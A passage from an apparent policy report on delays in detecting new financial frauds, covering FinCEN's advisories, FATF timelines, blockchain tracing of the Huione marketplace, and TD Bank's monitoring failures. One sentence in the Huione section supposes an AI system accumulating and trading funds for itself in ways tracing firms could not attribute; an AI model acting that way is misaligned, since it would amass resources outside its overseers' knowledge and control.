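These deadlines delay FinCEN by months rather than years. The lack of a common label is probably a bigger obstacle. FinCEN receives about 400,000 SARs a month. If 100 banks each sent two reports on a new fraud in its first month, one report in 2,000 would concern it, and the banks might describe it in 100 different ways. FinCEN can ask banks to use a key term only once it has recognised the scheme, so there is no label when one would help most.

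Banks could look for the pattern together, since Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets them share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. About 65,000 SARs mentioned such an exchange in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total, according to FinCEN. In three of the seven group interviews in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), representatives of financial institutions said that other institutions don't always answer within the 30 days the requesting institution has to file a SAR, or at all.

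FinCEN also learns little about which reports were right. GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. Analysts trying to identify the signs of a new fraud therefore don't have a ready supply of confirmed cases to compare with the false alarms.

### What FinCEN does with its staff and money

FinCEN produced about 540 analytical reports for law enforcement and other customers in fiscal year 2025, but it averaged fewer than ten advisories a year in the years before 2019. The two kinds of document are very different, but most of the analysts' effort seems to go into the reports. A detective who asks about a suspect has a case to finish, while no one is waiting for a list of red flags on a fraud that hasn't been named yet.

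FinCEN blames a shortage of resources for its slow progress with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which gave it many new duties. That law authorised extra money but did not appropriate it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) lists the president's budget requests for FinCEN and the amounts Congress later approved.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Approved ($ million) |
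|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 190.5 | 161.0 |
| 2023 | 210.3 | 190.2 |
| 2024 | 228.9 | 190.2 |
| 2025 | 215.7 | 190.2 |
| 2026 | 190.2 | 185.2 |

Over roughly the same period, the number of SARs rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025.

FinCEN also spent much of its effort on a project that it later cut back drastically. The 2020 law required it to build a database of the people who own American companies, and in October 2023 officials told GAO that this was their primary focus. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting, which one law firm estimated would free more than 99.9% of the businesses previously covered. Nobody knows how many warnings the same staff might otherwise have written, but they were building the database while losses from pig butchering were growing fastest.

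Staffing may have become a greater problem since then. In *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of the Treasury*, published in December 2025, deputy inspector general Loren Sciurba warned that the department had lost experienced people to retirements and resignations and that hiring limits made them hard to replace. Sciurba (2025) listed financial analysis among the skills the Treasury struggles to recruit, and thought the shortages might slow its response to emerging issues. Sciurba was writing about the whole department and did not measure the effect on FinCEN.

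Data systems are a less certain cause of the delay. Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data User Access and SORN* (2026) examined who can use FinCEN's data. According to FedScoop, it found failures in how FinCEN handles its data-sharing agreements with other agencies. Those failures concern data protection and don't show that analysts are slow to find patterns.

A lack of money can't be the main reason for the oldest delays. After the first official steps, banks waited 2 years 9 months for a red-flag list on business email compromise and 6 years 4 months for one on ransomware. Both waits ended before Congress passed the 2020 law. An alert of a few pages also costs very little compared with a national database.

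### The law that requires two studies a year

Section 6206 of the 2020 law requires FinCEN to publish information on threat patterns and trends at least twice a year, including typologies of emerging methods. According to JD Supra's *Review, then Reform*, Congress also wanted the publications to contain "data that can be adapted in algorithms" so that banks could build it into their monitoring software.

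FinCEN has published enough studies to meet the requirement of two a year, but at irregular intervals. Its *Financial Trend Analyses* lists 14 studies up to December 2025, not counting Spanish translations, which is more than the ten that two a year from 2021 to 2025 would require. FinCEN published eight of the 14 in 2024 and 2025. It published at most one between October 2021 and November 2022, and by June 2026 it had added only a translation that year.

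The studies are also slow. Nine of them have titles that give a period already over by publication, and the median time from the end of that period to publication was 11 months. A study of ransomware in the first half of 2021 came out three and a half months after the period ended, while one on the use of cryptocurrency in child sexual exploitation and human trafficking took over two years. These figures give some idea of how long FinCEN takes to turn a set of reports into a public analysis, even when it already knows what it is looking for.

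At least seven of the 14 analyses cover schemes for which FinCEN had already issued red flags, including ransomware, business email compromise and cheque fraud. FinCEN published its trend analysis of email compromise in the property market in March 2023, six and a half years after the first advisory. Such studies can show banks how a known fraud is changing, but the legal duty has done little to shorten the wait for the first list of red flags.

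Institutions' representatives in five of GAO's seven interviews wanted FinCEN to update its guidance more often for new threats, and those in six wanted more detailed red flags that they could turn into monitoring rules.

### Secrecy and the choice of subject

Officials may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, except as part of their official duties. An analyst who finds a fraud in 40 reports must therefore describe it without exposing the customers or the banks. For the same reason, FinCEN's advisories use case studies from which police have removed identifying details, or cases that courts have already decided. If neither kind is available, officials may have to wait for an investigation to finish or leave the example out.

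Police and prosecutors also have an interest in what FinCEN publishes, since a detailed description could warn the suspects in an open case. Congress accepted this concern in 2020 when it told FinCEN to give institutions more feedback but exempted anything related to an ongoing or closed investigation, which JD Supra called a "massive loophole". There is no public figure for how much time law-enforcement clearance adds to an ordinary advisory, though the six months for complex ones presumably include it.

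Someone first has to choose the subject. In the 2014 budget, Congress instructed FinCEN to issue an advisory on human trafficking, and it later encouraged FinCEN to cover foreign corruption and cybercrime. FinCEN's publications in fiscal year 2025 dealt with cartels, Iran, Chinese money-laundering networks, fentanyl, terrorist financing and fraud, most of which were priorities of the administration. When the president or Congress asks for a warning, FinCEN can move fast, as it did in May 2026. A new scheme without backing from either must compete with subjects they have prioritized.

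### How FATF and the Egmont Group reach agreement

FATF has to get many more people to agree. Its update on terrorist financing, published on 8 July 2025, is a fairly ordinary typology report and includes risk indicators for banks and authorities. France and a United Nations counter-terrorism body led the project, which drew on contributions from more than 80 jurisdictions and more than 840 submissions from companies, academics and think tanks (FATF, 2025). At 20 minutes per submission, one person would need seven working weeks to read them.

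The last steps were quick. FATF announced on 16 June that it would soon release the report, and published it 22 days later. Other documents take longer after members approve them. According to FATF's summary of its October 2025 meeting, the plenary adopted guidance on recovering criminal assets, due out the next month, and evaluations of Belgium and Malaysia, due in December after a quality review. Publication therefore takes from a few weeks to about two months.

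FATF's announcement does not include the date on which members approved the terrorist-financing project, so the earlier part of the timetable is an estimate. Suppose a member proposes a study of a new fraud in October and the plenary, which meets three times a year, agrees. The project team collects cases over the winter, discusses a draft in February, gets approval in June and publishes in July, nine months after the proposal. If one country objects to a passage in June, approval may slip to October and publication to November, 13 months after the proposal.

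On the strict count, even 13 months is less than half of the international lag for business email compromise, ransomware and pig butchering. The calendar could explain most of the 16-month lag for mixers. As at FinCEN, much of the delay seems to come before the project starts. A member has to want the study enough to lead it, and others need their own cases to contribute, which most won't have if the fraud has reached only a few countries.

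The Egmont Group follows a similar course, as it did with its bulletin on business email compromise. Its members, the national financial intelligence units (FIUs), also have trouble seeing a new scheme as a whole. Participants at an October 2026 conference in Vilnius observed that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders. The conference paper, GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), is weak evidence because it attributes no views to individuals, but the problem is plausible. If a fraud has victims in Portugal and mule accounts in Latvia, the Portuguese FIU receives reports from the victims' banks and the Latvian FIU from the mules' banks. Either FIU can ask the other about a name only if it already has that name.

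The European Union has given its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority the task of organising joint analyses, in which several national FIUs work on one cross-border case. In the example, analysts from both countries could combine their reports. This might well speed up recognition, but somebody would still have to notice that a case deserves a joint analysis, and the findings would go to investigators before they appeared in a public list of red flags, if they ever did.

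### The case for waiting

Some delay is sensible. If officials write a list after seeing only a few cases, it may describe the wrong thing, and banks may keep using it after the fraud has changed. FinCEN can correct its lists, as it did when it replaced its first ransomware advisory after 13 months, but it does not always do so. A casino representative interviewed for GAO's 2024 report said that FinCEN's guidance for casinos dated from 2008 and did not account for online gambling.

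However, waiting doesn't guarantee a red-flag list that lasts. The list for business email compromise took almost three years to appear and was still a poor fit for false invoices.

A vague list can also give banks too many false alarms. Institutions told GAO that without specific guidance, their systems may flag too much legitimate activity, which takes analysts away from more useful work. Whether avoiding this justifies a delay depends on how much money the fraud takes in the meantime.

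Suppose a rough list of red flags, published now, would stop 10% of a fraud's losses and cause 50,000 false alerts a month, each of which costs a bank $30 to check. The alerts would cost $1.5 million a month. If the fraud takes $20 million a month, the list saves $2 million and is worth publishing, but if the fraud takes $10 million, the list saves $1 million, which is less than the alerts cost. The list breaks even when the fraud takes $15 million a month.

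This favours patience with a small fraud, although officials may not know in the early months whether a fraud is small. It does little to justify the delay on pig butchering. Victims reported losing $2.57 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2022, or more than $200 million a month. If the real figures were anything like these invented ones, even a crude list would have prevented losses many times greater than its cost.

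The calculation leaves out honest customers, who may be the best reason for caution. A bank that can't tell them from criminals may close their accounts, a practice known as de-risking. In 2020 Congress ordered a GAO study of the problem and a Treasury strategy to reduce it, with particular concern for charities that work abroad. A false alert takes up about half an hour of a bank's time, but a charity that loses its account may be unable to pay its staff in a war zone. Red flags that mention a nationality, a type of document or a whole industry pose the greatest risk to honest customers, as the dispute over taxpayer numbers in the 2026 payroll advisory showed.

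Finally, criminals can read public lists. After FinCEN's 2016 advisory, business email compromise payments shifted from Chinese to American accounts. This may have been a reaction to the warning, although the growth of mule networks could explain it just as well. FinCEN can reduce the risk of tipping off criminals by sending sensitive details only to selected institutions. It can also favour signs that are hard to hide. For example, a scammer can easily use a bank account in a different country, but he can't easily avoid draining a victim's retirement savings, because they hold the money he wants.

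These arguments are much stronger against publishing a detailed list than against publishing a short description and a key term. A key term flags no customers by itself and tells criminals very little. FinCEN has published a key term first before, when it asked banks to write "COVID19" in their reports two months before it published any pandemic red flags. The key terms then multiplied, and a February 2021 notice listed in FinCEN's *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* consolidated them and their filing instructions. One term for one poorly understood scheme should be easier to manage, and the reports that used it would give analysts the cases they need to write a detailed list.

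## Do blockchain analysts and industry groups see new schemes earlier?

Private firms that trace cryptocurrency sometimes publish a warning well before officials do. On 9 July 2024 the tracing firm Elliptic exposed Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian online marketplace where scammers hired money launderers. FinCEN published its finding against the parent company 300 days after that, and its first red flags for such marketplaces almost 26 months after. But criminal money had begun reaching the group almost three years before Elliptic's report, and American officials had evidence about Huione that no firm could have found on a blockchain.

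### How an address gets a label

A blockchain shows payments between addresses but not who owns the addresses. Tracing firms sell that information. Chainalysis's main investigative product, Reactor, identifies owners in three ways, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). It assumes that addresses spending together in one transaction have the same owner, as academics did when they traced ransom payments. It looks for patterns in how a particular service moves its coins. It also uses information from outside the blockchain, such as leaked data, court documents and exchanges' records.

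The firm uses the outside information to label a group of addresses. For example, an investigator can send a small payment to a mixer and note which address receives it. If that address belongs to a group of 5,000, the firm can label all 5,000 as the mixer's.

Clients then screen their customers' payments against the labels, often with a score for how much of the money came from a risky source. Suppose a wallet receives $3,000 from a labelled marketplace and $7,000 from an ordinary exchange, then sends $5,000 to a customer's account at a second exchange. Nobody can tell which dollars moved, so the software needs a rule. A proportional rule attributes 30% of the payment, or $1,500, to the marketplace. A stricter rule treats all $5,000 as suspect. If the second exchange questions payments with more than 10% risky money and refuses those with more than 50%, it will question this payment under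 the proportional rule and refuse it under the stricter one.

A blockchain analytics firm can get a new label to its clients quickly. An exchange that already holds payments from illicit marketplaces doesn't need a new rule when the firm adds another marketplace to its database. Elliptic labelled hundreds of addresses belonging to Huione Guarantee and its merchants so that exchanges could screen for them, according to Catenaa's *Elliptic Research Scammers Exploit Huione Guarantee* (2024). Elliptic's clients could therefore act in July 2024 without any official document about Huione, while a bank that didn't buy the software had only the news reports.

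Labels cannot replace red flags, though, because they have the same limit as the SamSam addresses the Treasury published in 2018.

### Huione and the 300 days

Huione Group began as a currency exchange in Cambodia in about 2014. It set up its marketplace in 2021, supposedly for goods such as property and cars, but most listings were aimed at cybercriminals, according to ForkLog (2025). Mondaq describes such "guarantee marketplaces" as networks of Chinese-language chat groups on platforms like Telegram. The marketplace acts as a trusted go-between for people who can't safely trust each other. For instance, a scam operator who wants to turn $100,000 of stolen cryptocurrency into cash can let the marketplace hold the coins until the launderer delivers the cash.

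According to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), Huione Group received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. The table uses August 2021 as the onset. The dates of the private reports come from FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure regarding Huione Group, as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025).

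| Date | Step | Time from Elliptic's report |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Start of the criminal payments that FinCEN later counted | About 35 months before |
| 9 July 2024 | Elliptic exposes Huione Guarantee | |
| 15 July 2024 | Press reports that Tether, a stablecoin issuer, has frozen $29 million linked to Huione | 6 days after |
| 29 August 2024 | Chainalysis publishes its own findings | 51 days after |
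| 5 May 2025 | FinCEN publishes its finding and proposes a rule | 300 days after |
| 16 October 2025 | FinCEN publishes the final rule | 15 months after |
| 25 June 2026 | FinCEN proposes to extend the rule to successors | Almost 2 years after |
| 3 September 2026 | FinCEN's first red flags for guarantee marketplaces | Almost 26 months after |

The 300 days include work that a private firm doesn't have to do. FinCEN had to consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General before it could publish the finding. It also had to invite comments, because the rule bars American institutions from keeping correspondent accounts (accounts that a foreign institution uses to make payments through an American bank) for Huione. FinCEN gave one Huione company an extra 14 days to comment after its lawyers asked for more time.

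Elliptic took 35 months to expose the marketplace, about as long as FinCEN took to publish red flags for business email compromise. The payments had been on public blockchains throughout, so Elliptic presumably lacked the outside information that connected them to the marketplace. The same gap could matter more for AI-controlled accumulation. Software could group the addresses that an AI system used, but a firm couldn't label them correctly until somebody found out who or what controlled them. An AI system that traded for itself also wouldn't have to advertise in chat groups to find customers, as Huione's merchants did.

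The early warning also did little to stop the business. Another tracing firm, Global Ledger, counted more than $10 billion in one stablecoin moving through Huione wallets between 1 May and 17 June 2025. That is nearly as much as Elliptic had first counted on the marketplace in three years, although Global Ledger's total covers the whole group and includes legitimate payments. Huione had renamed its marketplace Haowang Guarantee in October 2024. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposes adding another company, H-Pay Service PLC, and any "successor entity" to the rule, and was open for comment until 2 August.

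### Private totals and private incentives

The tracing firms disagreed about the marketplace's size. Elliptic's first report put its transactions at $11 billion or more. Seven weeks later, Chainalysis built on that research and reported over $49 billion since 2021, according to The Record's *Cambodian scam giant handled $49 billion in crypto transactions since 2021*. In January 2025, Elliptic's total was $24 billion, about half of what Chainalysis had reported the previous summer. The totals probably differ because the firms assigned different addresses to the marketplace.

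None of these totals measures crime. SoS-VO's *Huione Guarantee Marketplace Exposed as Front for Cybercrime* reports that Elliptic's investigators acknowledged they couldn't link every transaction to fraud. FinCEN's $4 billion is a minimum for money it had identified as illicit, and Chainalysis's total is about 12 times as large. Reporting Chainalysis's total as the amount laundered would be badly misleading.

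The firms also sell the tracing software they used to make the discovery, so they have a reason to publicise their successes and little reason to list the schemes they missed. Huione is therefore good evidence that private analysts can publish first, but not of how often they do. The academics who followed ransom payments to BTC-e more than two years before FinCEN's list are a useful second example because they had no tracing software to sell.

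The first to publish a report on a scheme may also not be the first to know about it. FinCEN found that between 2022 and 2024 a North Korean with close ties to his country's foreign intelligence agency worked with officials of Huione Pay, the group's payment company, to move cryptocurrency and cash. He regularly met at least one of them in person. A tracing firm might see the resulting payments but not the meetings. FinCEN didn't say when American officials learned of the meetings, so it could have been well before Elliptic's report or during the investigation that followed.

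The FBI's alert of August 2023 is a firmer example of officials going first, as it came about eleven months before Elliptic's report. It attributed several thefts from cryptocurrency companies to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, and warned that the thieves might be preparing to launder another $40 million. Exchanges could watch for the stolen coins, but the alert, as FinCEN describes it, was about the thieves and not Huione. FinCEN later counted $37.6 million from North Korean thefts that had reached Huione.

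It can be hard to tell who informed whom. News of Tether's freeze came six days after Elliptic's report, but stablecoin issuers also freeze money at the request of the police, and the Justice Department says law enforcement has continuously traced fraud proceeds to Huione's addresses.

### How often are the labels wrong?

The best public test of tracing software came in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The government's experts used Reactor to connect more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer, and his lawyers called the software "junk science". Judge Randolph Moss held hearings in 2023 on whether the jury should hear the evidence.

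Some of the defence's criticisms of Reactor were sound. CoinDesk's opinion piece *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reports that a Chainalysis witness testified she was unaware of scientific evidence for Reactor's accuracy. Nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor itself, and Chainalysis kept no central record of Reactor's errors. The company also resisted requests for its source code, as Accounting Today's *Wall Street-Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial* reported.

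Moss still admitted the evidence. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), he found Reactor "highly reliable" and, if anything, conservative in grouping addresses. An FBI analyst had testified that subpoenaed exchange records routinely confirmed Chainalysis's labels. Agents had made undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor had labelled those addresses correctly. A competitor's software produced similar but slightly different results.

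The only precise figure came from a cooperating defendant in another case, whose review of a set of grouped addresses gave an accuracy rate of 99.9146%. If the same rate applied to the 900,000 Bitcoin Fog addresses, about 770 labels would be wrong, and an exchange might treat the innocent owners of those addresses as part of a criminal service. The figure comes from one check by one person, and it doesn't measure how many addresses the software missed. The error rate could be quite different for a service that hides more carefully.

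The defence's expert, Still, worked for a rival tracing firm. She argued that Chainalysis's labels were "unverifiable" and pointed out that the industry has no standards body. Mastercard then withdrew her testimony because the data she had relied on was also "unverifiable and unauditable", according to Fortune (2024).

Anyone with enough time can check which addresses spent together, but outsiders can't fully check the rules that rely on a service's habits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the government argued that publishing exactly how Reactor weighs those habits, and what would make it leave an address out, would help criminals avoid detection. FinCEN faces a similar choice when it decides how much detail to put in a public red-flag list.

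When Sterlingov appealed his conviction, the judges focused more on how the government had connected him personally to the mixer. *Sterlingov Appeal* (L33tz and Baydakova) describes one judge's objection to expert testimony that the same person had "likely" used two accounts with a shared internet address. The judge wanted a baseline for how often such overlaps happen by chance, since many people can share an address through a VPN (a service that hides a user's own internet address). According to Law360, the court still found the forensic evidence reliable enough when it ruled against him in September 2026. Sterlingov maintains that he was only a customer.

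A defendant can question the experts, but an exchange customer whose account is frozen because of a bad label may never learn which address caused it. Tracing tools have led to unjustified restrictions, according to CoinDesk's article. Labels are therefore better suited to prompting questions than to closing accounts automatically.

### Do industry groups warn sooner?

Industry groups were not the first to raise concerns about Huione. ICBA, a trade association for American community banks, supported the government's actions in October 2025 and again the following June in *FinCEN proposes further sanctions on Huione Group* (2026), almost two years after Elliptic's report. A trade association represents its members in Washington and isn't set up to investigate fraud, so ICBA's silence in 2024 is weak evidence of what individual banks had noticed.

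Groups that do investigate may have trouble passing on what they find. Participants at the October 2026 conference in Vilnius said that non-profit organisations map criminal networks without knowing whom in the financial system to tell, according to GCFFC. Banks also hold information they believe they can't share, although the law often lets them share more than they assume. A victims' group could therefore recognise a scam early and still have no effect on any bank's monitoring. GCFFC's account doesn't name the organisations or give dates, so it doesn't show how long such warnings go unused.

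### From a private finding to an official list

Private findings can reach FinCEN in several ways, most simply through publication. FinCEN's 2025 finding against Huione cites both Elliptic and Chainalysis. FinCEN also used commercial tracing software to analyze the North Korean thefts, so its finding isn't entirely independent of the private industry, though it also relied on non-public information. FinCEN acknowledged the limits of tracing and said it largely couldn't tell what North Korean users did with their coins after sending them to Huione.

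An exchange can also file a suspicious activity report when its software connects a customer to a labelled address. FinCEN then receives the private label along with the customer's name, which the tracing firm usually doesn't have.

Warnings about new schemes also spread through closed meetings. FinCEN Exchange, which began in December 2017, brings banks and other firms together with FinCEN and the police to discuss particular threats. In Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which dates from 2015, bank staff work with the National Crime Agency on live cases, while separate expert groups study types of crime and write alerts for a wider range of firms. A bank that spots something odd can ask whether others have seen it, and the police can tell it which suspicions proved correct. Outsiders can't easily measure how much time this saves, because participants hear warnings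 before the public does, and the public may never hear them.

The September 2026 alert shows how FinCEN can turn a private method into red flags. One red flag is a cryptocurrency address that appears on a messaging platform near Chinese-language money-laundering terms, according to National Law Review (2026). Another is an exchange in Burma, Cambodia or Laos that obscures its location or ownership. Staff can look for both signs even when no tracing firm has labelled the marketplace, so these red flags may stay useful after Huione's successors change their names and addresses.

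Some countries have reduced their dependence on lists. In anti-scam centres in Hong Kong and Singapore, bank staff and police sit together and try to stop payments before the money leaves. GCFFC wants other countries to copy these centres. It has also proposed a Wallet Attribution Center, where public and private bodies would use a common method to identify the owners of cryptocurrency wallets. That could help address the lack of shared standards that the Bitcoin Fog case exposed. FATF plans to write information sharing between governments and private firms into its international standards, though many banks would not feel safe using those standards until countries changed their own laws.

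## How long does a bank need to turn an advisory into a working rule?

A large bank that already holds the right data probably needs three to nine months to turn a published red flag into a working monitoring rule. If the data are missing, the work could take up to about 21 months. These figures are estimates, because no published survey seems to measure how long this work takes. The best-documented durations come from TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 over failures in its monitoring. More than ten years after FinCEN issued an advisory on one scheme, the bank still had no automated rule for it.

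### One red flag, step by step

One red flag in the 2023 pig-butchering alert is a customer who "uncharacteristically" cashes in savings early to send the money to a cryptocurrency business. The accounting firm Wipfli included it among the signs to note in *FinCEN alert on ‘pig butchering’ scams*.

Someone in compliance has to read the alert and decide who will act on it. Reading takes an hour or so, but assigning the work could take a week or two in a large bank, where separate teams may run the monitoring software, the fraud desk and branch training. The key term is quicker to adopt, since the bank only has to tell its analysts to write it in their reports.

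An analyst then compares the flag with the bank's existing rules. A rule for large outgoing wires might already catch a $40,000 transfer. But the comparison depends on an accurate record of what the rules cover. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD Bank's internal reviews wrongly reported for years that its software covered payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most payroll and bill payments. The software covered only international ACH payments, which were a small share of the total. Nobody had tested which transactions reached the system.

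Finding the data is often harder. This rule needs the maturity date of the savings product, the date the customer closed it, the wire, and a way to recognise that the recipient is a cryptocurrency business. The two dates are probably in the deposit system, but the monitoring software may receive only the wire. The bank would then have to build a data feed between the two systems and keep a list of exchanges up to date.

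The software may also receive wrong data. In July 2023, TD Bank discovered that about 7% of its outgoing international wires the previous month wrongly had "US" in the country field. Its rules for high-risk countries had therefore missed some of those wires, and the bank thought the error could be ten years old.

Writing the rule means turning "uncharacteristically" into numbers. The bank might raise an alert when a customer closes a savings product at least 30 days early, wires $10,000 or more to a cryptocurrency business within ten business days, and has sent no wire to such a business in the past year. An experienced analyst could draft this in a day. The last condition is flawed because scammers often start with a small payment. A victim who wired $1,000 in March would not trigger the rule when she wired $40,000 in April.

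### Choosing a threshold

Before releasing a rule, the bank runs the draft rule on past transactions. Suppose it tries two minimum amounts on a year of data. Each alert takes half an hour to review, and each true case takes another four hours to investigate and report.

| Minimum wire | Alerts | True cases | Share that are true | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,200 | 60 | 5% | 840 |
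| $25,000 | 400 | 44 | 11% | 376 |

The $25,000 minimum looks more efficient, but it misses 16 victims. Finding them takes another 464 hours, or 29 hours each. If an hour costs $60, the bank pays about $1,740 for each extra victim, all of whom sent at least $10,000. That is good value if a telephone call can stop the wire. However, the customer usually bears the loss on a wire she authorised, so a bank that considers only its own costs may choose the $25,000 minimum.

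The computer can produce the alerts overnight, but counting the true cases takes much longer because nobody has yet labelled old transactions as part of a new scheme. Reviewing all 1,200 alerts would take one analyst 15 weeks. She could review a random 200 in two and a half weeks, but would expect to find only about ten true cases, too few to estimate the total precisely.

She should also look at transactions just below the minimum, which banks call below-the-line testing. If she reviews 60 wires of slightly less than $10,000 and finds no victims, the true share could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. A sample this small can't confirm that the threshold is right, though it can show that one is badly wrong.

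Banks have more trouble checking how well they detect money laundering than how well they detect fraud. Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management*, a 2025 survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, notes that a missed fraud usually leads to a customer complaint, while missed laundering produces no signal. Asked about the difficulties of checking their financial crime systems, 57% of the banks named measuring performance and 45% named a lack of industry benchmarks. A bank that finds 5% of its alerts lead to reports may therefore have little to compare that figure with.

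The number of alerts a rule would generate also influences what banks monitor. When TD Bank considered adding every country it rated high-risk to its rules for cash machine withdrawals, it calculated that monthly alerts would rise by more than 250%. By then, senior compliance managers had approved only those changes to the high-risk-country rules that did not increase false alerts.

### Who checks the finished rule?

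Before a large bank releases a rule, people who didn't write it usually test it. They may check whether the data are complete, the logic fits the scheme, and the thresholds make sense. This could take a month or more if the same small team also reviews credit and trading models. In Deloitte's survey, only 40% of banks had dedicated staff with the expertise to validate financial crime models.

American bank supervisors relaxed their guidance on model risk management in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that it replaces a 2011 framework and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. The agencies say they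 will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance.

The new guidance also excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The savings rule probably falls into that category, since it only checks whether several conditions are true. A bank could therefore argue that it may release the rule after a short internal check. But it would still have the wider legal duty to run an effective programme, and FinCEN's findings against TD Bank included poor testing of its rules. A cautious bank will probably keep some independent check and try to shorten it.

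Once the rule is live, analysts need to know why it raised an alert. Otherwise they may see a customer moving her own money to a genuine company and close the case. The table gives estimated times for a large bank, next to the longest comparable delays at TD Bank.

| Step | Estimate | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and assignment | 1 to 2 weeks | |
| Comparison with existing rules | 1 to 3 weeks | |
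| Finding the data | 1 week, or 3 to 12 months if a new feed is necessary | 3 years to give Zelle payments their own codes |
| Writing the rule | 1 to 2 weeks | |
| Testing thresholds | 1 to 3 months | 13 months to analyse a proposed Zelle rule |
| Independent validation | 1 to 3 months | |
| Release and training | 2 to 6 weeks | 15 months from the end of that analysis to release |

Zelle lets people send money to each other from their bank accounts. The estimates assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends, so a bank that trained staff during testing could finish a little sooner.

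### Signs that software can't detect

Another flag Wipfli mentions is a customer who seems distressed or anxious to get her money in time for an investment deadline. The bank can act on this flag only by training the employees who talk to customers.

Reports from employees can be a much faster route than a new rule. TD Bank's policy was to sort employees' reports of unusual transactions within 24 hours. In May 2021, an analyst was investigating possible human trafficking that an employee had reported this way. Many of the accounts had used Zelle or similar services, some of them months earlier, and the monitoring software had raised no alerts.

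The route works only if the bank wants the reports. In another case, branch employees reported two members of a laundering network depositing cash at several branches. A manager told them they did not have to report the pair again for six months because an investigation was already open. FinCEN found that, after instructions like these, some employees assumed that compliance managers had judged the activity acceptable.

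Other flags depend on data that someone other than the bank holds. PYMNTS describes a sequence in which a victim drains her savings and then borrows. A bank can write a rule for that sequence only if she does most of it at that bank. Banks without blockchain data face a similar limit with flags about guarantee marketplaces.

The 2023 alert's flag for account access from unfamiliar devices and internet addresses is an intermediate case. A bank with online accounts probably records both, but its security team may keep them in a separate system. Compliance staff would then need regular access to that system before they could connect a strange login with a large wire. The lawyer Michael Lowe listed this flag in his summary of the alert and advised institutions to update their red-flag frameworks to match it.

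### TD Bank's ten-year wait

On 28 May 2014 FinCEN issued an advisory on funnel accounts, which receive cash deposits in one area and pay the money out in another soon afterwards. For example, one person might deposit cash in New Jersey and another withdraw it from an ATM in Colombia the next day. TD Bank had two rules for this pattern but had switched them off in 2013 because of data problems, intending to bring them back.

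Staff at one bank identified customers using funnel accounts in the spring of 2019. About two years later the bank introduced a manual check, and in 2024 it lowered withdrawal limits in some countries. By October 2024 it had still not started using its planned automated rules. In a sample from five high-risk countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, customers withdrew more than $750 million, nearly half of it in Colombia.

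The bank had plenty of warnings, but two software projects blocked changes to the rules for much of this time. It paused all rule changes while it upgraded its monitoring system, which it began in late 2016 and expected to finish by October 2017 but did not complete until December 2019. It then looked for a new supplier, chose one in early 2021 and began phasing in the new system in August 2024. During that second project, it added no new rules to the old system for four years.

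Cost was the other obstacle. Managers kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and one instruction called new rules "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. FinCEN found that the bank spent an order of magnitude less than its peers on compliance.

The Justice Department's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) state that the bank added no new rules, and made no substantive changes to existing ones, from at least 2014 to late 2022, but FinCEN's order records a dozen new rules between 2013 and 2015. Even if some of those came in 2015, the bank then went nearly seven years without adding another, though it removed at least nine. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 American rules.

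Untested thresholds can produce rules that rarely trigger, as the bank's Zelle rules show. The bank launched Zelle in April 2017 and in 2020 added it to two existing rules for wires, which flagged at least $10,000 coming in, or $9,000 going out, within five business days. But Zelle users could send no more than $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. A customer sending money would have had to use almost the whole monthly allowance in one week to trigger an alert, and the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules.

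Staff asked for a proper Zelle rule in October 2020, and it went live 28 months later, in February 2023. In October 2021, a colleague asked a compliance manager what criminals thought of the bank. The manager replied "Easy target" and mentioned the bank's old rules.

The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a functioning programme, and the Justice Department sought that maximum for almost ten years of violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024). In the invented example above, one day's fine would pay the reviewers of the $10,000 rule for about ten years, so TD Bank is a poor guide to the ordinary delay. Its software projects are more typical, since any bank replacing its monitoring system has a reason to avoid changing the old one.

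### Would the 2026 proposals shorten the delay?

On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new requirements for the compliance programmes of all the institutions it regulates. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed matching changes to their own rules at the same time, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). FinCEN is withdrawing its July 2024 proposal and replacing it with this one, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026).

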